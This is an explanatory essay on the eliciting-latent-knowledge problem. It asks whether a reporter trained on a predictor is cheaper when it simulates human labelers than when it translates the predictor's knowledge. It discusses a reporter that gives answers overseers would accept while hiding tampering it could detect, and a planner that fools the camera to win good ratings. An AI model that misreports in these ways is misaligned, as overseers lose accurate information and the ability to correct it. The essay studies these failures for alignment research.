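# Is it cheap for an AI's reporter to simulate human labelers instead of reporting what the AI knows?

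## The two reporters and why their cost matters

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. If a model predicts something about the world better than any person can, its internal state holds information that people want but can't check. A natural way to get that information is to train an extra component, a reporter, to answer people's questions about what the model has worked out. But people can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they already know, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) pointed out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that two different reporters could pass that training. One translates the model's own conclusions into human terms. The other works out what the people who wrote the training answers would have concluded, and answers with that.

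Which of the two comes out of training may depend on which is simpler or takes less computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, argued that simulating people can be simple and fast, because the work depends on how complicated people's picture of the world is, whereas the work of translating what the AI knows can keep growing as the model gets larger and stranger. The opposing view is that simulating people is harder than it sounds. A reporter that does this has to find out what people would see, contain what they know about the world, and reason from one to the other. Any of those jobs could require a long program, a slow computation, or translation after all.

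### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system operates them instead. The core of the system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the system took those actions. People rate predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage this second model rates highest.

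A search for plans that produce good-looking footage may select one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, because such a plan would rate as well as one that really protects the diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the planner finds ways around them.

The predictor, however, could hardly forecast the footage that follows tampering unless something in its computation reflected the tampering. This is roughly what it means to say that the predictor "knows" about it. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge and use examples where few would dispute the word. To get at that knowledge, they attach the reporter as a second output to the predictor, so that both draw on the same internal account of events. The reporter takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"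 and returns an answer. Human labelers supply the training answers for scenes they can follow, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious to anyone watching. The hope is that a reporter that answers perfectly on those scenes will also answer correctly about plans that no labeler could follow.

### Two models of the world, two ways to answer

ARC assumes that the predictor and the labelers both reason with Bayes nets, so that it can describe precisely what the reporter might learn instead. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. The probabilities of each variable's values depend on the variables that point to it. For example, "Did someone tamper with the camera?" and "Where is the diamond?" might both point to "What does the camera show?" Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out how probable the values of the others are.

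As an example with invented numbers, suppose the labelers think there is a 1% chance that the diamond is gone. They also think the camera would show a diamond one time in a thousand if the vault were empty, and always if it were intact. They then watch footage with a diamond in it. The weight of "gone, but shown anyway" is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, and the weight of "present and shown" is 0.99, so they should conclude that the chance the diamond is gone is about 1 in 100,000. This calculation takes one line of arithmetic with two variables but can become extremely hard with very many, even though it stays easy to draw a random scenario from the same net by sampling causes before effects.

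The predictor fixes the early footage and the planned actions, infers everything else in its own net, and reads off the later footage. Labelers see the early footage, the actions and the later footage, infer the rest in their net, and answer from whichever variables the question concerns. Call the labelers' net the human's model. Write *z* for the predictor's state once it has finished its inference, and *h* for the variables in the human's model. The two reporters are then:

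- The direct translator computes each variable it needs as a function of the predictor's state, *h* = *f*(*z*), and answers the question from *h*.
- The human simulator first extracts the observations, *o* = *g*(*z*), then infers *h* from *o* in the human's model, and answers from the result.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the translator's functions *f* with a predictor that has one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The labelers have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The translator loops over the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the labelers' values covers that spot. They say they have no general recipe for such functions and no general argument that the functions must exist. Both nets predict the same world well, so presumably each corresponds to it somehow, and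 translation would chain the two correspondences together.

If a robber carries the diamond out in full view of the camera, both reporters answer that it is gone. The translator finds the diamond in the robber's pack, while the simulator infers the theft from the footage, as anyone would. If the robber hacks the camera beforehand so that it keeps showing a diamond on its pedestal, the translator's answer doesn't change, because its input still has the diamond in the pack. The simulator, however, infers from the footage that the chance of theft is something like 1 in 100,000, and answers that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a safe diamond with a stolen one when the footage is identical, and any reporter that uses only the footage must give the same answer in both cases.

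The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the simulator's problem is structural, because the simulator reasons for itself from the observations when it could look the answer up in the predictor. It doesn't know the truth and choose to please people instead. The simulator also need not copy a tired or careless labeler. People might have the person who planned a camera hack write the labels, since that person knows what happened, and a reporter that imitated an ordinary onlooker would then get those labels wrong. ARC replies with a stronger simulator that uses best-effort inference, meaning the most accurate inference in the human's model that its computation allows. This reporter could spot the hack wherever the human's model has the concepts for it, but it would miss a hack that exploits physics that model leaves out. ARC still calls it a human simulator, and the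 dispute is over how much computation it needs.

### Why the labels don't decide it

If the labelers never make a mistake, both reporters answer every training example correctly, so their losses are the same. More examples of the same kind won't make the translator's loss lower than the simulator's, because labelers produce every answer by drawing conclusions from observations, and the simulator does the same.

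Labelers' mistakes put the translator at a further disadvantage. When a labeler is fooled, the simulator reproduces the wrong label, while the translator answers correctly and is penalized. The mistakes that matter are the systematic ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), which still frames the problem with ARC's two reporters, notes that models have an incentive to fit systematic errors in feedback. It cites sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as a simple pattern that is rewarded during training.

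ARC nevertheless put labeling errors to one side. Its reasons were that people have many plausible ways to cut error rates, and that the choice between the reporters would stay open even with perfect labels. The training objective makes the second reason precise. For a reporter *r*, training minimizes

total(*r*) = answer loss(*r*) + λ × cost(*r*),

where the cost term is a regularizer, a penalty on some property of the reporter other than its answers, and λ sets how heavily it counts. (ARC's pseudocode uses 0.1.) With clean labels the two answer losses cancel, and the reporter with the lower cost wins, however small the difference and whatever the value of λ. With imperfect labels, suppose the translator loses one point on each mislabeled example, the simulator loses none, and mistakes make up a fraction ε of the data. The translator then wins only if

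ε < λ × (cost of simulator − cost of translator).

So if the translator has a lower cost, training can tolerate some labeling errors and still select it. Without that advantage, even flawless labels aren't enough. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. Christiano and colleagues observe that if 10,000 examples suffice, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, while a billion examples without a single mistake would take a rate of about one in a billion. Raising λ lets training tolerate more errors, but too high a λ favors the reporter with the lowest cost of all, which ignores the question and always says "yes".

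Training can favor a simpler reporter even when the objective includes no explicit penalty. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and common practices such as stopping training early also favor simpler functions. It is much less certain how closely this tendency matches any precise measure a penalty would use, so arguments about explicit penalties apply only loosely to ordinary training.

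### Two prices

A reporter can be "cheap" in description length or in running time. Description length is the number of bits or parameters needed to specify the reporter, given the predictor. It excludes the predictor's own size and counts only the parts that turn the predictor's state into answers. ARC's sketch of a penalty on description length sums the squares of the reporter's weights, which is a crude proxy. Running time is the computation the reporter uses to answer one question.

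A short program can take very long to run. For example, the most naive way to do inference in a Bayes net is to list every possible world, discard those that conflict with the observations, and add up the probabilities of the rest. This takes only a few lines of code, but with 300 yes-or-no variables the list has 2^300 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Conversely, a table of ready-made answers takes almost no time to consult but an enormous number of bits to write down. So even if we know the simulator is simple, we don't yet know whether it is fast, and a penalty on description length may select a different reporter from a penalty on computation time.

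### One bad case is enough

ARC's claim about cost is weaker than it sounds because of the method behind it. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a test case, a possible way for the predictor and the labelers to reason, and the builder says which reporter the training ought to produce in that case. The breaker then names a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may object that the case contradicts itself or that training would select the good reporter. If neither objection holds, the scheme has failed and the builder must propose another.

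The case has to be coherent, but it doesn't have to be likely. The failure also has to be plain, with an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question that the predictor had the right answer to. ARC wants schemes that survive such cases because it fears that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Real predictors won't be tidy Bayes nets, but ARC thinks they will probably do something similar as part of their computation. On this view, their messiness might postpone the problem to larger models but wouldn't remove it.

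To defeat a penalty on description length, the breaker needs one coherent predictor for which simulating labelers takes fewer bits than translating. To defend the penalty, the builder needs simulation to take more bits in every coherent case. If simulation usually takes more bits, that would help anyone training an actual system, but it wouldn't refute ARC's argument, which needs only one counterexample. We also can't tell from ARC's argument how often the bad case would arise.

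*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) call for entries to a contest in early 2022, lists the features of the bad case. The human's model is simpler than the predictor's, by as wide a margin as the breaker likes. A single variable in the human's model may depend on a constant fraction of everything in the predictor, which would make translation arbitrarily long and slow. Inference in the human's model is easy, or at least easy enough for the simulator to answer as well as the translator does. ARC assumes these features rather than deriving them from facts about AI systems or people, and it invited entrants to show that some of them were impossible or couldn't occur together. Many of the 197 proposals relied on AI assistants to help people label better. When ARC announced the results, it granted that a simulator of such heavily assisted people might be "too slow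 or complex" to win, but said that showing this would take a new argument.

### The counterargument in three parts

Such an argument can draw on ARC's own account of what the simulator has to specify: how to extract the observations, the whole of the human's model, and how to do inference in it. A skeptic can object at each point, and each objection could be true or false independently of the others.

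1. Extracting the observations needs translation. In the SmartVault this looks false, because predicted footage is exactly what the predictor outputs. But labelers might also rely on someone who walks into the vault and looks. What that person would see may exist only in the predictor's own terms, somewhere in its state, and finding it there could be the same sort of work as finding the diamond.
2. The human's model is long to specify. The translator needs definitions of the concepts that a question mentions, while the simulator needs all the concepts and the relations between them. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* makes a similar point about question-answering systems in general: "predict what people think" is a short phrase, but a system still has to learn to reason as people do. The same post expects the simulator to be the simpler reporter anyway when the predictor is very large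 and uses unfamiliar concepts, and ARC's reply also turns on the predictor's size.
3. Inference in the human's model is slow. Even a simple question may require inference across the whole net, where the translator could look the answer up. This holds only if the training questions pose hard inference problems, and ARC doubts that they must.

The second claim concerns description length and the third concerns running time, while the first could raise either. A proof that inference is slow would therefore not help a scheme that penalizes only length. Each claim also needs a comparison with the translator, since a penalty on length or time still favors a long or slow simulator if the translator is longer or slower.

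## Finding the labelers' observations and beliefs inside the predictor

A simulator that had to translate the predictor's knowledge before it could simulate anyone would lose most of its advantage, because it would pay for translation and then for simulation as well. Whether it has to depends on what it must take from the predictor. A formula in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, a forum post on the same problem, makes this explicit. Let *s* be a possible history of the world as people picture it, *O*(*s*) what someone would observe if that history were the real one, and ω what they actually observe. An idealized person then answers a question *q* with

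HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω)).

The P term is the probability that inference in the human's model assigns to each history, given the observations. Everything on the right-hand side except the question and ω belongs to that model. The simulator therefore has to take only ω from the predictor, and it needs no translation if the predictor already expresses ω in the form people receive.

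### When labelers see only the footage

Everything that SmartVault labelers see is an input or an output of the predictor, so extracting their observations is easy, and it doesn't get harder as the predictor gets stranger. Christiano and colleagues point out that if someone changed the predictor's internals but kept the videos in the same format, the same simulator would still give consistent answers. Changing the internals can turn a translator's answers into gibberish, because its functions refer to particular internal variables.

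Extracting the labelers' observations from the predictor does add some complexity to the reporter. ARC pictures the predictor as first working out what is happening and then turning the result into video, with the reporter branching off between these stages. A simulator attached there needs either a connection to the video stage or its own copy of it. If people withheld the connection, the copy could take a long description, which might get longer as the predictor's internal state came to look less like video. ARC's test case avoids this problem because its predictor is a Bayes net in which the footage is itself a variable, and picking out one variable takes almost no description. That is enough for the breaker, but the footage might be harder to extract from a real network.

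The predictor also gives probabilities for many possible videos, while a labeler watches just one. The simulator has to sample one video and answer from that, or do this for several videos and average the answers. Repeating the process adds running time but makes the simulator almost no longer.

### When labelers have other evidence

Labelers might also visit the vault, read a guard's report or check instruments. This extra evidence makes them harder to simulate only if it changes some of their labels. If visitors always find what the footage led people to expect, a simulator that uses only the footage fits every label. But if the training data include an intact vault and a burgled one with identical footage, and the visitors label them differently, that simulator gets one of them wrong. To fit both labels, a simulator also has to locate the visitors' observations inside the predictor.

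If a visitor walks in and looks at the pedestal, the simulator has to construct the visitor's view from the predictor's state, because that view isn't among the predictor's outputs. In ARC's example, where the predictor records what is at every point in space, the simulator would have to work out which surfaces face the visitor, how light falls on them and what colors reach the eye. That could easily take more code than the translator's loop over the same points. The simulator could instead check only whether something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal, but it would still have to find the object on the pedestal among the predictor's variables. That is the translator's job plus a step for the object's appearance, so extracting this kind of evidence is nearly the full translation problem. The two reporters would also disagree less often, since a hacked camera doesn't fool someone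 in the room, although a good enough fake diamond still would.

An exception would be a predictor that had learned to forecast footage from any camera position people specify. The simulator could set the position to the doorway at eye height, and the predictor would render the view. This would mainly add the running time of one more prediction.

If the predictor has already worked out what a guard saw and wrote, the simulator only has to find the words of the guard's report, not the diamond. Text has a fixed format, so finding it in the predictor's state is a small translation problem. But training on camera footage pushes the predictor to work out the wording only if the wording affects what the camera later shows, for example because a colleague reads the report and locks a door. Otherwise the predictor's state may not contain the report. The simulator would then have to work out what the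 guard could see, which is as hard as constructing the visitor's view, and also what the guard would write about it. A comment under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that there are many ways to word a correct answer, so predicting someone's wording requires a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks.

Now suppose labelers can read a scale under the pedestal whose readings the predictor doesn't forecast. The simulator needs a single number, which it can get by adding up the masses resting on the plate if it can tell which of the predictor's variables stand for mass. This is a small translation problem and may be simpler than recognizing a diamond. But labelers see the scale's display, not the weight itself. If a thief rewires the scale so that it keeps showing the old weight, labelers will think the diamond is there, and a simulator that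 computed the true weight would predict the wrong label. To match the labels, it has to follow the signal through the wiring, which takes more work for each part that someone could tamper with. Training the predictor to forecast the scale's readings too would make extraction easy again, and people might well want to do that anyway because the readings would help with training.

The objection that extraction needs translation therefore applies only to evidence that exists solely in the predictor's own terms, not to evidence the predictor forecasts directly. ARC can choose a test case in which the labelers only watch footage, but someone designing a training set could instead collect labels that depend on visits.

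### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

Once it has the observations, the simulator needs a model of how labelers reason from them. It may not have to encode this model from scratch, because a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already models people. If the reporter reuses parts of the predictor, which is called weight sharing, the simulator could be reduced to a pointer, meaning instructions for finding the predictor's model of people and using it. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together.

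Earlier in 2021, Paul Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* had made this the main worry. The system in the post takes in video from the past few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers after the events happen. Christiano compares an "intended" model, which is essentially the direct translator, with an "instrumental" model, which predicts the answers that the labeling process will produce. Both contain the same world model. If that world model is good enough, it already covers people and how they label data, so the instrumental model only has to point to the part that represents what gets into the training set. The intended model needs many rules connecting the world model to natural language, even though the world model already includes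 people who speak that language.

As an illustration, Christiano assigns a trillion bits to the world model, 10,000 to the translation and 1,000 to the pointer. Both models include the world model, so only the 9,000-bit difference between the translation and the pointer matters. The argument depends on the pointer really being short.

The simulator first has to find the predictor's model of people. This is easy if the predictor has one general component for how people reason. It is harder if the predictor uses many separate shortcuts, such as one for how guards walk their rounds and another for how thieves react to alarms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a more extreme predictor, which makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology that don't mention what individuals believe or want. It should predict well what individuals say, but it might have no component that corresponds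 to one person drawing a conclusion. However, the clearest failures ARC describes require a predictor that understands the question, and ARC counts being able to forecast people's answers to almost any hypothetical question as sufficient for this. A predictor that can do that must contain something the simulator can use, even if it is awkward to find.

The model of a person then has to be given evidence. For people in the scene, the predictor supplies this itself. It works out what a guard can see from where the guard is standing and forecasts what the guard does next. But labelers may watch the footage weeks later in another building, and nothing the vault camera records depends on them. The simulator has to run the model of a person on the labelers' evidence, and that model may take its input in the predictor's internal terms, such as which objects are in view, rather than as pixels. The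 simulator could get around this by running the predictor on an imaginary scene in which someone watches the footage on a screen. This takes at least one more prediction, and it works only if the predictor can handle such scenes.

Christiano and colleagues face a similar difficulty elsewhere in their report, where they want an AI to predict how a person would answer under conditions that may never arise. They aren't sure this is a reasonable demand, and they find it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead has to consider such conditions, at least implicitly. A model that only forecasts camera footage may never have learned to consider them.

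Last, the simulator has to extract the labeler's conclusion. The easiest way is to predict what the labeler would say when asked and copy that answer. This takes very little work for yes-or-no questions. Christiano's pointer to the training set does the same thing, since it picks out the entry someone makes rather than the belief behind it. Reading the belief directly would require finding which of the predictor's variables represent it. If the predictor models minds in unfamiliar terms, that could be as hard as finding the variables that represent the diamond.

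### Someone in the room and someone watching the video

How hard it is to find the labelers' observations and beliefs inside the predictor depends heavily on where the labelers are. In the simpler of two labeling processes in Christiano's post, people ask someone who lives in the world that the system models. The world model could forecast that person's answer like any other event. ARC's labelers, by contrast, only watch footage, and the simulator has to assemble the evidence they see.

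Suppose a guard is in the vault when a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The predictor has to reflect the guard's discovery somehow, because the guard is about to raise the alarm. A labeler who sees only the footage from before the alarm believes the diamond is safe, so a pointer to the guard's belief gives the right answer and a pointer to the labeler's belief doesn't. If the thief instead swaps the diamond for a fake in view of the camera while the guard is looking away, the labeler is right and the guard is wrong. If nobody is in the vault at night, the predictor has no guard's belief to point to.

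An example in Christiano's post shows why training data may not distinguish a reporter that follows a person in the room from one that follows the labelers who watch a video later. Someone counting the chairs in a room takes a quick look and misses a hidden one. The labelers go through the video more carefully but miss it too, so the label doesn't show which of them the reporter has learned to follow. (Christiano's own point is that such a mistake does harm only if the model knows about the hidden chair.) In the comments, Christiano adds that what someone in the room said may be an important source of evidence for the labelers, although with enough other signals they could usually ignore it. When they do use it, the simulator has to use the model of people twice, first to predict what the person in the room says and then to predict what the labelers make of it.

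Using the pointer takes the least computation when someone in the scene is in the same position as the labelers. Suppose the vault has a guard who watches the camera feed on a monitor and sends for help if anything looks wrong. To forecast what happens in the vault, the predictor has to forecast the guard's reactions, so it has to work out what a person watching the feed would conclude. The simulator then doesn't need to convert the evidence, and the predictor has already done the inference, so the simulator could look up the guard's conclusion about as quickly as the translator looks up the diamond.

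### Telling the predictor's beliefs from its other representations

A predictor that forecasts what people do may represent many things that it doesn't treat as true, such as what the thief thinks the guard has noticed, what the guard thinks the thief is after, and a plan the thief considered and dropped. These can mislead the reporter, which has to use only the predictor's own conclusions about the vault. Simple training scenes don't teach the difference, because the guard's and the labelers' beliefs about where the diamond is match the predictor's. Later experiments examine how models represent people's beliefs.

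Training could therefore produce a reporter that copies the beliefs of whichever well-informed person is in the scene, and so is neither the translator nor the simulator. This reporter would do almost no inference of its own, so the objection that simulating people is slow doesn't apply to it. It would fail on scenes with nobody in them, but a training set might contain few of those, or the reporter might handle them another way.

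A reporter could also read a few facts that are easy to find in the predictor's state and guess the rest as a person would, since training doesn't restrict it to what the labelers saw. If the predictor has a plain variable for whether the vault door is open, the reporter can use it as an extra observation and skip a hard inference from the footage. Its answers still fit the labels on scenes where the labelers are right. This mix of translation and simulation could take less computation than either of ARC's two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator. The pure simulator therefore sets only an upper limit on how much computation a reporter that gives wrong answers needs, and showing that this limit is high wouldn't rule out the mixed reporters.

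### Why ARC does not rely on borrowed machinery

Although weight sharing seems to make it very easy to simulate the labelers, Christiano and colleagues leave it out of their main argument. They say Christiano had weight sharing in mind in the 2021 post, and that other discussions, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, implicitly assume it. In ARC's counterexamples, however, the simulator contains its own description of how people reason.

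ARC's main reason for changing focus is that blocking reuse wouldn't solve the problem. Even if a method kept the reporter from using the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter could build its own model of them, and that could still be simpler than translation. A method that stopped this as well would have to rely on something other than simplicity. In most other respects, a simulator with its own model behaves like one with a borrowed model, so ARC expects the self-built version to be harder to defeat. It is also the more general counterexample, because it applies to predictors in any domain, including those that never have to forecast a person. ARC calls the change only a small step forward.

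To prove that the simulator must be long, a skeptic has to rule out both a short pointer to the predictor's model of people and a short self-built model, since the simulator can use whichever is shorter. Difficulties with the pointer can add to the simulator's length only up to the length of a self-built model. Showing that a self-built model would be very long isn't enough either, unless the predictor has no model of people that the simulator could borrow.

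### Can the translator make use of people too?

If the predictor's model of people can make simulation easier, it might also make translation easier. The people it models use natural language, so it contains a lot of information about what words refer to. Christiano's post proposes a way to use this information. The system has a shared world model with two heads, one that gives the intended answer and one that predicts what people would answer. Learning has two stages. The first specifies both heads and about half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest of the world model, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions.

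Most imaginable people would use words in some other way, and the heads would then disagree. Once the translation is in place, this condition rules out nearly all of those people, so describing the ones that remain takes fewer bits. Let *N* be the size of the world model, a trillion bits. The first stage takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits, since it includes both heads. If the condition saves 10,000 bits, the second stage takes *N*/2 − 10,000. The total is *N* + 1,000, the same as for the world model with the pointer alone.

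The saving is that large only if a randomly drawn model of people is no more likely to use language correctly than a randomly drawn translation. Christiano puts both chances at 2^−10,000 and says the argument fails if random worlds are a better source of correct language use. Even when the argument succeeds, the result is a tie. To break it, Christiano adds a more thorough labeling process that catches some of the ordinary one's mistakes, and assumes that predicting this process takes 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary one. Predicting the ordinary labels then no longer fits the data, and predicting the thorough ones takes more bits than a combination that includes the translation. Christiano calls this set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

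The scheme also has a loophole, because learning could make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other. Christiano concludes that this could at most recover the bits used for translation. In the discussion he says he doesn't particularly expect this formulation to work, though the general approach still interests him. Evan Hubinger then worked on the idea with him. Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

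By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues were quite skeptical that people inside the predictor would help the translator. They discuss this under another proposal, which favors reporters that make the predictor itself shorter to describe. The predictor models people and the sensors they use, so a translator that settles what people mean by "diamond" makes those people shorter to describe. But the simulator does this too, because it specifies how people answer questions just as completely. If the translator takes 10,000 bits to describe, the simulator takes 9,000, and each shortens the description of the people in the predictor by 5,000, then the net lengths are 5,000 and 4,000 bits, and the simulator is still 1,000 bits shorter. The translator would have to make up the difference by shortening the rest of the predictor, an approach that doesn't depend on the predictor containing people.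 ARC describes such attempts as "treading water". It expects the same of other ways of exploiting weight sharing, but doesn't prove it.

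## How long a description each reporter needs

If |*x*| is the number of bits that *x* takes to specify, the two reporters have these description lengths:

|simulator| = |human's model| + |inference procedure| + |observation extraction|

|translator| = |*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|

where each *f* computes one human concept, such as the diamond's location, from the predictor's variables. Both reporters also need some way to work out which concepts a question is about, but that costs them the same and drops out. Inference and extraction take comparatively few bits when labelers only watch footage, so for those labelers the comparison is mostly between the human's model and a dictionary that connects it to the predictor.

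### Definitions without relations

Christiano and colleagues begin with the intuition that the translator needs a shorter description than the simulator. To infer from footage that a diamond is safe, the simulator needs a description that includes the facts that diamonds stay where people leave them, that thieves want them, and that a working camera pointed at one will show it. The translator only has to identify a diamond among the predictor's variables. The predictor has already used its own account of how diamonds behave to set those variables, so the translator doesn't have to repeat it.

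As an example with invented numbers, suppose the human's model has 100,000 yes-or-no variables and each depends on five others. The model needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations of values those five can take. At 10 bits per probability, that is 320 bits. Naming the five variables adds about 17 bits each, which brings the description of one variable to roughly 400 bits and the whole model to 40 million. The translator is then shorter than the model if its functions average fewer than 400 bits. A function that just points to one of a billion predictor variables takes about 30 bits. But 400 bits is only about 50 characters of text, and a function that has to search the predictor's variables and run elaborate tests on them could easily need more.

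The translator's advantage is much larger if it has only one question to answer. ARC considers training separate reporters for different kinds of question, or even one reporter for a single fixed question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A translator for that question needs only a few functions, while the simulator, on ARC's account, still needs the human's entire model. It probably doesn't need all of it, because what labelers know about cooking doesn't affect their conclusions about the vault, and a simulator without that knowledge could still match every label. It would still need what they know about cameras, burglars and fake diamonds if the training scenes involve them.

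Christiano and colleagues think even a reporter that answers only one question could be of some use, because people could train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow one they already trust.

### A fixed length against a growing one

ARC replies that no part of the simulator's total depends on the size of the predictor, because training a larger network to forecast the footage doesn't change what people know. The translator's functions, however, have to connect human concepts to whatever concepts the predictor uses, and they may get longer as the predictor gets larger. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents the room in terms of low-level physics. If it uses rigid bodies, the functions have to specify which arrangements of bodies count as a person. If it uses molecules, they also have to specify which arrangements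 of molecules count as a body, and atoms and fields would add further layers. ARC sees no obvious upper bound on the length of these functions, even for a single kind of question.

In the invented example, inference and extraction take another 2 million bits, which brings the simulator to 42 million. The translator's functions start at 100 bits each and double in length whenever the predictor becomes ten times larger. A one-question translator uses five of these functions.

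| Size of predictor | General translator (bits) | One-question translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 10 million | 500 | 42 million |
| 100 times larger | 40 million | 2,000 | 42 million |
| 1,000 times larger | 80 million | 4,000 | 42 million |
| 10^17 times larger | 1.3 trillion | 66 million | 42 million |

Restricting the reporter to one question makes the crossing come much later but doesn't prevent it. If only a tenth of the human's model is relevant to that question, the simulator shrinks to 6 million bits and the crossing comes at 10^14 instead of 10^17. The result depends much more on the growth rate than on that fraction, and no measurement supports the doubling.

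If the functions grew in proportion to the predictor instead, the general translator would become longer than the simulator after one tenfold increase, and the one-question translator would after five tenfold increases. If the functions stopped growing at 300 bits each, neither translator would ever be longer than the simulator.

So the argument depends on whether the functions keep growing, and ARC's main support for this is that nobody has shown why they would stop. That is enough under the rules of its builder-breaker game, but it is weaker as a forecast. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't very realistic and couldn't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They expect translation to be relatively easy to pick out if the predictor differs from people only in using deeper physics. They worry more about predictors whose internal workings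 don't match any concept people would recognize, and they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks. But they consider it possible that language models mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't yet identified.

We have some reason to expect short translation functions in language models, because human concepts are built into the text they learn from. But human concepts are unlikely to be the best ones for prediction at every scale. A predictor with unlimited computation would do better to simulate the air molecules than to rely on human concepts. The functions might therefore get shorter as models improve and then longer again, in which case we could infer little about much stronger models from short functions in today's.

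### When labelers learn from AI systems

The other half of ARC's argument, that the simulator's length stays fixed, looks doubtful once labelers have AI assistants. ARC supposes that assistants could speed up "doing science", its term for everything people do to improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. A simulator of these labelers has to do inference in the best model that people could reach and understand within the available budget. ARC wants a method that takes only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, so a larger predictor comes with a larger budget for assistants. A commenter on the 2021 report objected that the human's model would then grow too, and so would the simulator.

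ARC agreed that this could happen but gave two reasons for putting less weight on it. First, there may be a limit to how good a model people can reach through science, however much help they have. If so, the simulator's length levels off, while the translator's may not. Second, ARC imagined the assistants sharing their parameters with the predictor, since assistants with many parameters of their own would add a lot of computation to training. Most of what the assistants teach people would then already be in the predictor, where the simulator could reuse it. ARC added that length and running time don't differ in kind here, and that it had no strong view.

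A limit on human science would settle the matter in ARC's favor, but such a limit is only conjectured. The simulator would also end up shorter under a weaker assumption, that assisted people learn more slowly than the predictor's functions lengthen. Christiano and colleagues argue that training by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, may produce some kinds of knowledge more easily than people can. For example, a model that predicts a protein's folded shape may be much easier to train than one that can also explain why the protein folds that way.

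The objection has more force for narrow questions. If labelers learn how a certain pattern of memory access can corrupt a camera's output, a simulator has to include that knowledge wherever it changes their labels. The translator for "Is the diamond in the vault?" can stay the same, because the question is still about the diamond. People might try giving labelers so much help that no simulator of them is as short as the translator. But extra knowledge lengthens the simulator only if it changes the training answers, and even then a shorter program might produce the same answers, so it would be hard to tell how many bits the help had added. This approach would also have limited use, because if assistants could feasibly teach people everything the predictor knows, people could answer the questions themselves, and the reporter would only save them time.

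### Why reuse saves a limited number of bits

ARC thinks the translator may save running time by reusing inference that the predictor has already done. A commenter asked why this reuse wouldn't also save description length. The reply was that it does, but by at most the complexity of the human's model, which is constant however large the predictor is. The saving in running time can be as large as all the computation the simulator spends on inference, which can increase as computers get faster.

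In the invented example, the simulator takes 42 million bits. Even a translator of zero length would be only 42 million bits shorter, while a translator for a large enough predictor could be longer by any amount. The rate of labeling errors that a length penalty can tolerate is λ times the number of bits by which the translator is shorter than the simulator, so it can never exceed λ × |simulator|. Assisted labelers would raise that limit by making the simulator longer, but only while their knowledge keeps growing.

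### Is there a ceiling on the translator?

If the translator could be arbitrarily complex, no training process could be sure of finding it, because any search stops at some level of complexity. The alignment researcher Abram Demski concluded that ARC's problem is solvable only if someone can show that correct translations aren't too complex. Christiano replied that ARC's claim was weaker than this. The translator may grow without limit as the predictor grows, but it might never exceed, say, 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. He suggested a possible ceiling:

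translator ≤ part of the predictor that does the work + *c*,

where *c* depends only on the human's model. The idea is that the predictor "knows" only what it uses to make better predictions, so a reporter shouldn't need more machinery than the predictor uses, apart from what it takes to deal with people. Christiano offered this as a hope and didn't prove it.

Even if the ceiling holds, the translator may still be longer than the simulator. For a predictor of a trillion bits, 0.1% is a billion bits, far more than the simulator's 42 million. At that ratio, the translator is shorter only for predictors below 42 billion bits. The ceiling would mean that training the translator is practical if people had some other way to select it.

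It is also unclear whether the ceiling holds for description length, since Christiano was talking about computational complexity. Christiano and colleagues say the hardest cases include those where identifying human concepts in the predictor takes more bits than describing the predictor. This could happen if the predictor applies a few simple laws to an enormous number of atoms, because a function that identifies which arrangements of atoms are diamonds may take longer to describe than the laws. ARC's cellular-automaton example has this form.

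The narrow definition of "know" creates another difficulty. A predictor might represent the diamond's location and the vault's boundaries without ever comparing them, so the reporter has to compare them to say whether the diamond is inside. That step is easy, but other questions could require much longer calculations, and people could ask an unlimited number of questions. If the predictor has worked out that a screen will permanently block the camera, what happens behind the screen may no longer affect the footage. In that case, the predictor doesn't know about it under this definition, even if its state still represents it.

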